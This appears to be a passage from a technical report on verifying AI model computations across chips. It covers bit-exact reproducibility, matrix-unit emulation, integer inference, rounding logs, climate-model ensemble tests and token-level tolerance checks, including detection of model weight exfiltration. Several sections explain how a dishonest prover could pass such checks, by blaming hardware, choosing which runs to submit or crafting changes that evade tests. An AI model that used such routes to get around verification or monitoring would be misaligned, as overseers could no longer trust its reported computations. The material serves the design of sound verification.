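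A second rerun on a different chip can show that the verifier's own hardware was at fault, because the new result will match the prover's record. But if the prover's chip made the error, the reruns will all match each other and not the record, just as they would if the prover had lied, so they can't clear an honest prover. Since an honest prover can fail the test and a dishonest one can blame the hardware, Cankaya goes too far in arguing that a full record leaves the prover no plausible deniability and turns verification into a simple pass or fail.

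More samples would help tell them apart. A defective chip should cause mismatches mainly in its own records, and may fail again when inspectors test it, while a prover who regularly misreports its work will probably cause mismatches on many chips. Each record should therefore include which chip did the work. After a single mismatch, the verifier should rerun more records from that chip and from others before accusing anyone. A one-off memory error may leave no further evidence, so the agreement also has to set a limit on unexplained mismatches.

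In use A, each state can protect itself by running the model on two of its own chips and comparing the digests before it commits to a result. This doesn't protect against software bugs, which affect every run. Yang and colleagues tested 110,813 random matrix shapes and found that cuBLAS left out the end of some very long sums in 60 of them. Two honest states using that version of cuBLAS would get the same wrong number.

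## Exact agreement across chips and vendors

Fixing or recording the batch size gives identical bits only if both sides use the same model of chip. Rival states may not both own that chip, and each may trust only domestically made chips. If they use different chips, the matrix unit is the hardest obstacle to identical results.

A processor's ordinary arithmetic units follow IEEE 754, a standard that fixes the result of each basic operation to the last bit. A unit must normally return the representable number closest to the exact answer, so two chips that perform the same operations in the same order get the same bits. Matrix units don't follow the standard. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that correct rounding after every addition would need relatively expensive circuits, which makers may not consider worthwhile because AI models tend to tolerate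 rounding errors. A matrix unit instead lines up several products and adds them in one step, as described earlier for the A100. Each maker decides how many products to add per step, how many digits to keep and how to round. The Open Compute Project, an industry body, has standardized some short number formats but not the arithmetic.

A small sum shows the effect. Suppose the running sum is 1 and the unit has to add four products of 2^-25, or about 0.00000003 each. The exact answer is 1 + 2^-23, which FP32 can represent. According to measurements cited by Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 add with 24, 25 and 26 bits. The leading 1 takes up one bit, so the smallest step they keep is 2^-23, 2^-24 and 2^-25 respectively. AMD's MI100 adds 16-bit products exactly and then rounds to the nearest FP32 number, but it takes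 four products at a time in fp16 and only two in bf16. These rules give the following results:

| Chip and input format | What happens to the four products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V100, fp16 | It cuts each one to zero | 1 |
| A100, fp16 or bf16 | It cuts each one to zero | 1 |
| H100, fp16 or bf16 | It keeps all four | 1 + 2^-23 |
| MI100, fp16 | It adds all four exactly | 1 + 2^-23 |
| MI100, bf16 | It adds two, rounds back to 1, and does the same again | 1 |

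Chips from the same maker can also treat very small numbers differently. The fp16 format stores numbers below about 0.00006, called subnormal numbers, with fewer digits. AMD's MI100 supports these numbers, but its successor, the MI200 series, doesn't. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make even a small matrix multiplication give the same results across devices.

Chips that share a design can agree exactly. Cankaya ran the same model on the same text on seven types of NVIDIA GPU. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 all gave identical bits. The A100 and the A40 gave different bits from each other, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Kernel choice may explain part of this difference. An agreement should therefore list the chips that have matched in tests rather than just name a generation.

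The conclusion by Khattak and colleagues applies to two different matrix units doing the same floating-point multiplication. Two parties can still get identical bits in four ways, all of which researchers have tried. They can do the arithmetic outside the matrix units, or one of them can simulate the other's matrix unit in software. They can also switch to integers, which need no rounding when added, or tell each other which way they rounded.

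### Ordinary arithmetic in a fixed order

Besides matrix units, a GPU has ordinary arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores. They follow IEEE 754 in FP32. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about settling disputes between computing providers, presents RepOps, a library that uses only these units. To compute one entry of a matrix product, RepOps adds the products to a running sum one at a time, from first to last. The entries don't affect each other, so the GPU can still compute many of them in parallel, in any order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the cosine.

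Both sides also have to agree on when to round. A chip can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can round only once, after both operations, in a fused multiply-add (FMA). The two methods can give different bits even when the order of addition is the same.

On an A100, RepOps made inference with a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 58% longer and training take 67% longer. On the T4, which has less memory, the overheads were 218% and 374%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger A100, they were 98% for inference and 126% for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). All these figures compare RepOps with standard software that also computes in FP32. Most AI services use 16-bit formats and matrix units, which are much faster. Zhu and colleagues found that serving a model entirely in FP32 made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long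 as in 16 bits. The RepOps overhead comes on top of a slowdown like this.

Adding the numbers one after another is also the slowest fixed order. To sum 1,024 numbers this way, the chip needs 1,023 additions, each of which must wait for the one before. It could instead add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds. This order is also fixed, so two chips that follow IEEE 754 would still agree. Yang and colleagues built this paired order into the compiler for Triton and tested it on 27 kernels that sum lists of numbers. On two recent NVIDIA GPUs, 19 of them ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler was free to choose the order.

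Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse, a faster inference system that improves on Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast. LayerCast stores weights in bf16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 before multiplying. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, but LayerCast leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS, which picks different kernels on different GPUs. ReproFuse picks the kernel from the shape of the matrices alone, by the same rule on every GPU. It uses only FMAs on the ordinary units, splits long sums into fixed segments, and adds the partial sums in a fixed order.

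The team tested seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. ReproFuse gave identical bits on all three GPUs for all seven, while LayerCast did so for none. A few LayerCast results matched on two of the three GPUs because cuBLAS happened to use the same kernel on both.

ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, mainly because it reads the 16-bit weights and converts them inside the chip, whereas LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of each matrix to memory and reads it back. But this comparison is little help in judging ReproFuse's speed relative to an ordinary server, which would use the matrix units. Without those units, the H100 loses its main advantage, and for most layers it was slower than the L40S.

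The team then ran three language models on four sets of test questions. In ordinary bf16, 31% to 100% of the questions in a set got different text on at least one pair of GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, the text matched for every question except one, and the final answer to that question was still the same.

These results concern the generated text. ReproFuse fixes the order of operations only in the linear layers, where the model multiplies its intermediate values by its weights. Attention, normalization and the final choice of token still use kernels that may vary with the GPU. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between either of these and the H100. Two states that compared digests of the text would nearly always get a match, while digests of all the logits would nearly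 always differ if only one state used an H100. Fixing the order in the remaining kernels would solve this, and RepOps does so for the models it supports.

### Simulating the other side's chip

A matrix unit always gives the same result for the same input, even though it doesn't follow the standard. A verifier that knows the unit's rules can therefore reproduce its results in software on an ordinary processor, and the prover can keep using its fast kernels. Since NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules, researchers work them out by experiment.

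*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of such experiments. To find out which products the unit adds first, the researchers set two of them to 2^20 and −2^20 (roughly plus and minus a million) and all the others to 2^-20. Then they repeat the multiplication with the first two products set to zero. If both runs give the same result, the two large numbers must have cancelled before the small ones were added, so the unit adds that pair separately. If the unit adds everything in one step, the small numbers are lost when it aligns them with the large ones, and the results differ. By testing every possible group, the team reconstructs the whole order of addition. Further tests show how many digits the unit keeps, how it rounds and how it handles subnormal numbers.

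Their simulator then reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices exactly. It covers three generations of NVIDIA GPU (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and three number formats (fp16, bf16 and an 8-bit one).

Such tests can't cover every case. Khattak and Mikaitis estimate that a single sum of 16 products in an 8-bit format has about 10^77 possible inputs. They try ten million random ones, correct their model whenever it disagrees with the chip, and repeat until they find no more disagreements. Mistakes can survive for years. An earlier study reported that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds, but newer tests by Khattak and colleagues indicate that it adds exactly. A verifier whose simulation doesn't match the prover's record should therefore repeat the calculation on a real chip of the same type before accusing anyone.

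Simulating a whole model requires simulating more than the matrix unit. Cankaya's emulator, from the last section, also copies the order in which each kernel combines its partial sums and the points at which it rounds to bf16. To reproduce the special circuits that approximate exponentials, Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to the GPU and stored the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also has to imitate the compiler, which merges some multiplications and additions into FMAs.

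Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. On a text of 4,000 tokens, it predicted 71 million intermediate values from one attention block on an A100 without a single wrong bit. It also matched the feed-forward block, the other main part of a layer, on four types of GPU running kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. It matched a run of the complete model on an A100 too, but only on short texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

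Ordinary software uses cuBLAS instead. Because its rule for picking kernels is unpublished, Cankaya looked up and catalogued the kernel it uses for each matrix shape. One mismatch remains on the H100, where cuBLAS picked an undocumented kernel for a text of 100 tokens, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication came out different. The mismatch did not occur in the tests with 250 tokens or more.

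Yang and colleagues rebuilt cuBLAS's matrix multiplication in Triton. They list every setting that affects the output bits, such as where a kernel splits a long sum and how many products each instruction adds, and leave out those that affect only speed. They worked out these settings for cuBLAS from timing measurements and numerical tests. Their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit in every test on an H100 and two newer GPUs, apart from the cases affected by the cuBLAS bug described earlier. The rebuilt kernels still need an NVIDIA matrix unit, but anyone can read their code, which helps a verifier because the cuBLAS code is secret.

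The same team wrote programs that compare two compiled kernels without running them. The checker traces which numbers each kernel adds at each step. It ignores the order of the two inputs within a single addition, but any other difference counts. The checker sometimes fails to recognize equivalent kernels, but if it reports that two are equivalent, they give the same bits for every input. A prover could use the checker to show that a new, faster kernel gives the same results as the one it declared.

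Emulation on ordinary processors is slow, but a verifier needs to check only a sample. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a verifier that checks 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long. If the prover misreports one record in 1,000, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching at least one false record in a day's sample. The arithmetic alone would need about three server processors, and Cankaya suggests allowing at least ten times as many for the emulation. That multiple is an estimate, so the real number could be much higher.

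By the same estimate, use A is also feasible. A model with ten billion parameters that reads a satellite image as 10,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10^14 operations per image, or roughly two minutes on one processor with the tenfold allowance. A hundred processors could check 10,000 images in three and a half hours. A state without the agreed GPU could take part with its own processors if somebody had built an emulator for the model.

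### Integers instead of floating-point numbers

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the sum fits into the available bits. A program that uses only integers can therefore split a sum between any number of cores or machines without changing the answer.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that runs existing models this way. It converts each weight to an integer between −265,720 and 265,720, with a scale that sets the size of one unit. It also converts the intermediate values to integers before each matrix multiplication. It then multiplies and adds in 64 bits, which leaves room for more than 100 million products, far more than any real model adds up. It reduces the result to a manageable size by multiplying it by another integer and dropping a fixed number of binary digits. It looks up exponentials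 in a precomputed table of integers.

The program still rounds when it rescales, so the parties have to agree on a rounding rule. Tritify rounds halves away from zero, so −2.5 becomes −3. The 8-bit integer chip design in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) rounds halves up, so −2.5 becomes −2. Either rule works if everybody uses it. The TFA design specifies every operation to the bit, so its designers can check the chip by comparing its output byte for byte with that of a software model.

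Tritify produced the same digest of all the logits of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor. Karim also split the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air across three machines. Its integer weights take up 427 gigabytes, more than any one of the three could hold in memory. A single machine then repeated the computation, loading parts of the model from disk as needed, and the digest matched at every layer.

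The integer model differs slightly from the original. The integer and floating-point versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the same token first at 509 of the 512 positions in a test text, and the other three were near-ties. If three differences in 512 were typical, about 44% of 100-token answers would differ somewhere from the original's, by the formula given earlier for diverging texts. Karim found no differences in the answers to the prompts tested, so the rate in practice may be lower. Two states can still match each other's outputs, because both run the integer version. But they should measure its accuracy separately, because test results for the original may not apply.

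Speed is a bigger problem. Even after optimization, tritify needed 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with the half-billion-parameter model, and Karim claims no speed advantage over floating-point software. Two states checking a few thousand images could accept that speed, but a company with millions of customers couldn't. Karim is also the only author and works for the company behind the software. Outsiders can't confirm the results until Karim publishes the code and full digests, which are promised with the release.

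Integer arithmetic doesn't have to be this slow. According to Yang and colleagues, a GPU's matrix units can multiply 8-bit integers exactly and add up to about 131,000 of the products in 32 bits with no risk of overflow. The Ozaki scheme uses this to multiply longer numbers by splitting each into 8-bit pieces, which takes several times as much work. A model built for 8-bit integers wouldn't need the splitting, but it would keep far fewer digits than tritify does.

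### A log of rounding decisions

The two parties can also use rounding to remove small differences between their chips' results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies this to training. The trainer and an auditor with a different GPU both compute in FP64, a 64-bit format, and round to FP32 after each intermediate step. Their FP64 results differ only in the last few digits, so both usually round to the same FP32 number.

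The exceptions are values that lie almost halfway between two FP32 numbers. Suppose the shorter format contains only whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer would round down to 2 and the auditor would round up to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

The trainer must not log the rounding direction for every value. Suppose the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor gets 3.0001. If the auditor followed the log and rounded up, it would get 4. The trainer therefore logs the direction only for values near a midpoint between two rounded values, and the auditor rounds all others as usual. This works as long as the two GPUs' results never differ by more than a known limit, which has to be small compared with the distance between neighbouring FP32 numbers.

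The team used this method to train ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The results were identical on three NVIDIA GPUs of different generations.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will always stay within the extra digits. They also object to the size of the log, which they put at 18 megabytes per training step for GPT-2, or 180 gigabytes for 10,000 steps. They describe this GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiment used the 117-million version, so the log for a large model could be much bigger than their description suggests. They put the extra time at 20–40%, less than RepOps needs for training, though the two figures come from different models and hardware.

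A dishonest trainer could also log a false rounding direction to push a number up or down. An auditor can limit this by following the log only where the value it computes itself is also near a midpoint. Srivastava and Boneh, who helped develop this method, later worked on Hawkeye, which needs no log because the verifier copies the chip's arithmetic exactly.

Two states checking a shared model could also use a log, provided they followed a certain order. The first state would run the model, commit to its output and publish the log. The second would then run the model with the log and commit to its own output. Both would reveal their outputs only after the second had committed.

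### What has matched across vendors

Nearly all the GPU results above come from NVIDIA hardware. None of these experiments shows a complete language model producing identical bits on an NVIDIA GPU and an AMD GPU, and none includes Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend, two other kinds of AI chip. Cooper and colleagues argue that their method should work on any chip with correct FMAs, but they call bit-for-bit agreement across vendors an open problem because the vendors' software differs as well as their hardware.

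Ordinary processors from different makers have produced identical results, as in Karim's test on Apple and AMD processors. Karim also reports an identical digest when six machines with two kinds of processor shared one model. The results of tritify have matched between a processor and a GPU only for a single matrix multiplication, using the GPU built into an Apple chip. In a demonstration by RepOps's developers, certain Llama models give the same bits on a processor and a GPU.

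Some of the tools needed to match results between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs already exist. Khattak and colleagues have built software models of three generations of AMD matrix units that agreed with the real chips on ten million random sets of inputs. Cankaya expects that the emulator could be extended to AMD with such models, but hasn't done it. The checker by Yang and colleagues can read AMD kernels but compares them only with other AMD kernels.

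The matrix units in AMD's MI100 and MI200 series may also offer a shortcut. With FP32 inputs, they add the products one at a time, in order, and round to the nearest number after each addition, just as an ordinary FMA loop does. If the software feeds in the numbers in the same order, these units should therefore return the same bits as an FMA version of the RepOps loop on an NVIDIA GPU. This follows from the published description of the AMD units but still needs testing on real hardware.

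For use A, the two states can avoid the problem by choosing a small model and running it on ordinary processors, using either integer arithmetic or FP32 with a fixed order of operations. They can test beforehand on their own machines whether the results match.

In use B, the prover has already chosen its chips for speed, and emulation is the only one of the four methods that lets it keep using its normal kernels. The verifier then needs an exact description of the prover's matrix units, which anyone with access to the chip can get by running tests like those in Hawkeye. If the verifier can't buy the prover's chip, the agreement would have to give it some, or at least let it run the tests on them.

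## How climate modelling judges results that do not match exactly

Climate models stay in use through several generations of supercomputers, so climate scientists learned decades ago how hard it is to get identical bits from different chips. They still compare bits where they can. But when a model moves to a new machine, they use a weaker test, which checks whether the new results could plausibly have come from the old setup.

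### Why a rounding error changes the weather

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes temperature, wind, moisture and other quantities for every cell at each time step, starting from the results of the previous step. The equations are chaotic, so a tiny difference between two runs grows roughly exponentially.

A much simpler chaotic formula behaves the same way:

x_next = 4x(1 − x)

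If two starting values between 0 and 1 differ by 10^-14, the gap between their sequences doubles at each step on average, so the sequences are unrelated after about 47 steps. Yet the long-run average is 0.5 for almost any starting value. In a climate model, the individual values correspond to the weather and the long-run average to the climate.

The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), diverges even faster. For *Nine time steps* (2018), Milroy, Baker and colleagues ran its atmosphere model twice, changing the initial temperatures by about 10^-14 in the second run. By the tenth step, after five simulated hours, the global averages of nearly all variables agreed in only a few digits. Salil Mahajan, who also works on testing climate models, writes that such runs become independent within a few days.

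### Where exact comparison still works

CESM should give identical bits if the version, settings, machine and number of processors stay the same. According to *Batch 1* (2019), a description of test programs for weather and climate software, the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also has to give identical bits when the number of parallel tasks or threads changes. This requires conservative compiler settings, which slow the model somewhat.

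Exact comparison makes testing easy, because a programmer who tidies up the code and gets the same bits knows that nothing has changed for that input. But a new machine or compiler usually changes the bits even when everything works properly.

A program can preserve exact agreement by making its sums independent of the order in which numbers are added. To do this, it can keep the running sum in an accumulator wide enough to avoid rounding until the end. According to Yang and colleagues, this requires 2,098 bits for a sum of 64-bit numbers and 4,288 bits for a sum of products, and takes several times the work of ordinary summation.

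James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen developed a method that needs fewer computing resources, which they refined with Peter Ahrens in 2020. It produces the same sum every time, though not necessarily the exact one. The program cuts every number at the same fixed places before adding. If it drops everything below the hundredths, for example, then 812.347, 0.256 and 3.118 become 812.34, 0.25 and 3.11, which add up to exactly 815.70 in any order. To lose less accuracy, the real method also keeps separate sums for finer pieces, so each number takes several operations instead of one.

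Intel's mathematics library, oneMKL, has a reproducible mode that instead relies on fixed conditions. Yang and colleagues report that repeated runs give identical bits only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Intel warns that fixing the instruction type can more than halve the speed.

Reproducible sums alone don't make a climate model give the same bits everywhere, because fused multiply-adds and exponentials can still cause differences, as they do on GPUs.

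### From expert judgement to rounding growth

For a long time, climate scientists dealt with such changes by running the model on the new machine for several hundred simulated years, typically 400. They compared the results with those from a trusted machine and gave everything to a senior climate scientist for approval. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, call this process informal and largely subjective. (This Baker, who works at NCAR, is not the lead author of the RAND paper discussed earlier.)

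Rosinski and Williamson proposed a test in 1997 that needed less computation. They ran the model twice on the trusted machine, the second time with a tiny change to the simulated temperatures, and measured how far the two runs drifted apart over several simulated days. A new machine passed if its results drifted from the trusted machine's original run no faster than the altered run did.

This test stopped working for CESM when its atmosphere model got new formulas for processes too small for the grid to show. Small differences in the input to these formulas can produce large differences in their output. Results therefore drifted past the permitted limit within the first few time steps, even when there was no error.

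### The ensemble test step by step

Baker and colleagues dropped the attempt to follow a single run. They compare new runs with an ensemble, a large set of runs that differ only in tiny changes to the starting conditions. The test works as follows:

1. On a trusted machine, run the model 151 times for one simulated year, with a different random change of about 10^-14 to the initial temperatures each time.
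2. For each run, average each of 120 variables over the year and the globe.
3. Standardize each average by subtracting the ensemble's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Combine the standardized variables into principal components, described below, and keep the first 50.
5. Run the new setup three times, also with random temperature changes, and compute the same 50 components.
6. Mark a component as failed in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean.
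7. Reject the new setup if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the variables. The first one has the weights that make this sum vary most across the ensemble, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The components are uncorrelated, unlike the original variables, many of which rise and fall together.

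This lets the test detect unusual combinations of values. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds, each of which might be normal by itself. Suppose rain and cloud cover correlate at 0.9 across the ensemble, and a new run has rain 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and cloud cover 1.5 below. Neither value would fail alone, but the component that measures the difference between them hardly varies across the ensemble, so the new run lies 6.7 standard deviations from that component's mean.

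The rule in the last step is lenient because with 50 components, an honest run will have two or three outside the limits by chance. If the components are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a given component falls outside the limits in at least two of three runs is about 0.6%. The chance that this happens to three or more of the 50 is about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues chose the limits by simulation and got a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

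The ensemble takes a lot of computing, but it has to be run again only when a new version of the model produces a different climate. A one-year run takes a couple of hours on fewer than 1,000 processor cores, and all 151 can run at the same time. CESM comes with a summary of the ensemble, so a user with a new machine has to do only the three new runs.

### What the ensemble test has caught

Baker and colleagues first tried five changes that should have been harmless, such as different compilers, and all five passed. They then changed 11 settings that climate scientists expected to affect the climate. Ten of these changes failed, each with 9 to 45 failed components.

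The test has also found real errors. One version of CESM passed on every machine except Mira, an IBM supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The model's energy balance was wrong there because of a mistake in the code that generates random clouds. The mistake affected only machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order, and Mira was the only one in the group.

In another case, developers replaced the sea-ice code with a new version that wasn't supposed to change the climate. The new version failed with all three compilers. It had 19 or 20 failed components, while the old version had at most one. The developers found several errors that separate tests of the ice code had missed.

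A third failure, with 38 failed components, came from version 15 of Intel's compiler at a high optimization setting. The team stopped using that combination instead of looking for the fault, because finding it in such a large program would have taken too long. The ensemble test doesn't locate errors, and according to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018), tracing one failure in CESM took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition.

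The one altered setting that passed was a 10% reduction in a diffusion coefficient, which controls how strongly the model smooths out small-scale motion. This change mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain, which disappear in an annual global average. *HECT* (2020) also argues that the test discards information and can therefore miss changes that affect the climate.

### Nine time steps instead of a year

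Milroy and colleagues found that the ensemble varies enough for a test after nine time steps, or about four and a half simulated hours, so the model doesn't have to run for a year. The shorter run needs about a seventieth of the computing time. Their test uses 350 runs and 108 variables, and takes the global averages at the ninth step instead of averaging over time.

The two versions usually agree, but they are sensitive to different changes. To compare them, the team ran each altered model 30 times and tested all 4,060 possible selections of three runs. The following table shows how many of these selections failed:

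| Change to the model | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| 10% less diffusion | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surface north of 57°N reflects no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times higher | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The short test can be very sensitive, since it rejected the glacier change, which affected only 0.36% of the grid cells. But it also rejects runs that use a different random number generator, a change that shouldn't matter for the climate.

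The test can also reject honest runs on different hardware. CESM failed on NCAR's Cheyenne supercomputer in 92.2% of the selections when the compiler could use a set of instructions that includes fused multiply-adds, and in 2.1% when it couldn't. On a machine at the University of Colorado, turning off only fused multiply-adds reduced the failure rate from 77.2% to zero. Fused multiply-adds are a legitimate way to calculate, so the false-positive rate of 0.5% applies only to new runs of the reference setup, and an honest party with different hardware may fail far more often.

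### Current practice on GPUs

Price-Broncucia and colleagues expect GPUs to make bit-for-bit agreement even harder, perhaps impossible. CESM has included the ensemble test since 2016, and the group has now adapted the nine-step version to a second atmosphere model, MPAS-A. They point out that a failed test shows only that two setups differ, and that the new one may even represent the physics more accurately.

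*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes moving the Japanese atmosphere model NICAM to new software that runs on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. An AI coding agent translated about 140,000 lines of code under human review, and the team checked the result at three levels.

First, they recorded the inputs and outputs of individual routines in the original program and gave the new routines the same inputs. The outputs normally had to agree to within one part in 10^13, or 10^-12 in absolute terms. Next, they compared the complete models over 30 or 60 time steps. Finally, they ran 100 simulations with each version and found that the averages and spread were statistically consistent.

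The second level caught an error that the first had missed. All the routines for radiation and other physical processes had passed, but in the complete model, the heat radiation reaching the ground was wrong. The new program lacked a step that reconstructs the surface temperature at the start of a simulation. The tests of individual routines couldn't reveal this because they took the temperature from the original program's records.

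### The same climate is not the same run

*OP-E8.4 Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, a page from the US climate-modelling project E3SM, distinguishes three kinds of change to a model: those that leave every bit the same, those that change the bits but not the climate, and those that change the climate. Ensemble tests separate the second kind from the third. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) recommends these tests for changes that nobody expects to affect the scientific conclusions, and says that the tests check whether results are distinguishable, not whether they are correct.

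For a climate scientist, two runs with different weather and the same climate are equally good. The two states with their satellite images also need to agree on which images to flag. Suppose each state's model flags 40 of 10,000 images. The totals and average scores could match exactly even if the two lists had no image in common. The states could still use a statistical test to check whether one side's software has a general fault, but they would have to compare the results image by image to agree on a list.

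In use B, the verifier wants to know whether the prover did a particular computation. The test treats all 151 runs in the reference ensemble as equivalent, although they are different computations, so a prover could declare one of them, run another and pass. The prover might not have to run the model at all. Since the summary of the ensemble is public, it could invent 120 plausible averages and submit those.

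### When somebody wants to pass

The climate tests assume that errors are accidental. Milroy and colleagues designed the changes in the last two rows of the table to pass the short test, so those rows show what can happen when errors are deliberate. The simulation starts on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sunlight for the first few hours, so how much the surface reflects makes no difference then, although it makes a large difference in summer. The change to soil drainage starts deep underground and takes months to affect the atmosphere.

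Such changes were very hard to find. The team tried many modifications, but none that climate scientists and software engineers suggested worked, so it had to construct the two examples itself. The difficulty is reassuring if errors are accidental, but an adversary needs only one change that works. Milroy and colleagues recommend running the one-year test only after a failure in the short one. This saves honest developers a lot of computing, but an adversary who passed the short test would never face the longer one. Even in the longer test, the change in the far north would pass 58% of the time.

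The adversary could also choose which runs to submit. On Cheyenne with the extra instructions, about 300 of the 4,060 ways to pick three runs out of 30 still passed, so a prover free to choose could easily have found a passing set. The verifier should therefore wait until the prover has committed to its program, then choose the starting conditions and the dates and regions to compare. This would defeat invented averages and selective reporting, but not a change that takes effect only in a situation the verifier never tests.

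Rivals would also have to agree on the reference ensemble. Baker and colleagues rely on a trusted machine and the experience of CESM's scientists, and acknowledge that they can never be certain the ensemble covers all acceptable variation. Milroy's team had earlier found that the test classifies changes more accurately when the ensemble includes runs from several compilers. By analogy, two states could combine runs from both sides' machines. But a state planning to cheat could then contribute unusually variable runs to widen the range of results that pass.

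The routine tests for NICAM leave much less room for cheating. Because both programs start from the same recorded input, chaos has no time to magnify the rounding differences, and the permitted error can be tiny. Cankaya used the same principle when feeding identical tokens to a language model under different conditions, and tolerance checks for language models also rely on it. As the missing surface temperature shows, a verifier also has to confirm that each step's input is the output of the step before. Otherwise, a prover who supplies the inputs could pass the check at every step even though the computation as a whole is wrong.

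## Accepting AI outputs within a tolerance

A tolerance check accepts a result that lies within a stated distance of the verifier's own, instead of requiring identical bits. It can reject an honest run (a false positive) or pass a dishonest one (a false negative). Suppose the logits of honest runs differ from the verifier's by up to 0.1, while those of a substitute model that needs less compute differ by anything from 0.05 to 2. A limit of 0.1 accepts every honest run but also some runs of the substitute, while a limit of 0.04 rejects every run of the substitute but also some honest runs. The verifier can reduce both errors only by collecting more evidence, for example by averaging over many tokens.

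In use A, a tolerance on the logits can settle most answers. If each logit differs by at most 0.1 between honest runs, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits differs by at most 0.2. So if one state finds a gap of more than 0.2, an honest run by the other state must give the same answer. The states can leave images with smaller gaps to human analysts. This method requires the states to reveal the logits, not just digests.

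### Why the verifier reads the prover's text

Comparing the final texts would be a poor test, because two honest runs can diverge after a single differing token. A verifier who counted differing words couldn't tell an honest run that diverged early from a run of a different model.

The verifier can avoid the problem by feeding the prover's own tokens into the model. At each position, the model computes logits for the next token from the prover's text so far, and the verifier checks whether the prover's next token fits them. A flipped token then counts as one small discrepancy and doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Like the replay in LLM-42, this takes a single forward pass, so it is faster than generating the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput at three to five times that of generation.

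### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

With greedy decoding, the verifier only has to check whether each token has the highest logit, or nearly the highest. With random decoding, an honest prover sometimes picks an improbable token, so the verifier also needs the seed. Many serving programs, including vLLM, pick tokens by adding random noise to each logit z and taking the token with the highest total:

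s_i = z_i + T · g_i

Here T is the temperature, and the program generates the noise g from the seed. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the program picks each token with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula.

In the earlier example, the logits are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and the temperature is 1. If the seed gives noise of 0.1 for "yes" and 1.3 for "no", the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, and an honest prover answers "no". The verifier uses the same seed and gets the same noise, so its totals differ from the prover's only by rounding errors.

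The token test in *DiFR* scores each token by how far its total falls short of the highest one. In the example, "no" scores 0 and "yes" scores 0.2. Rounding can easily cause a score of 0.002, but many large scores suggest a different model, temperature or seed. The verifier caps each score so that a few outliers don't dominate the average. It then averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the result with a limit based on runs it knows to be honest.

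Without the seed, a verifier can still check whether the tokens are plausible on average, but this check is easier to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues ran a degraded version of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its tokens were as plausible on average as the original model's. The check without a seed then did little better than guessing, while the token test, which uses the seed, still detected the change.

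### How much honest variation remains

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, define a distribution that describes the variation left among honest runs once the seed is fixed. They treat the model's token probabilities p as slightly random, since rounding errors vary from run to run. The fixed-seed distribution is the probability, over honest runs, that the seed σ leads to the token t:

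P(t | σ) = Pr[Sample(p, σ) = t]

In the example, "no" has a probability of 27% when the seed is unknown. With the seed above, "no" leads by 0.2, so nearly every honest run outputs it and its fixed-seed probability is close to 100%. A different seed might make the two totals almost equal, and honest runs might then split 60 to 40.

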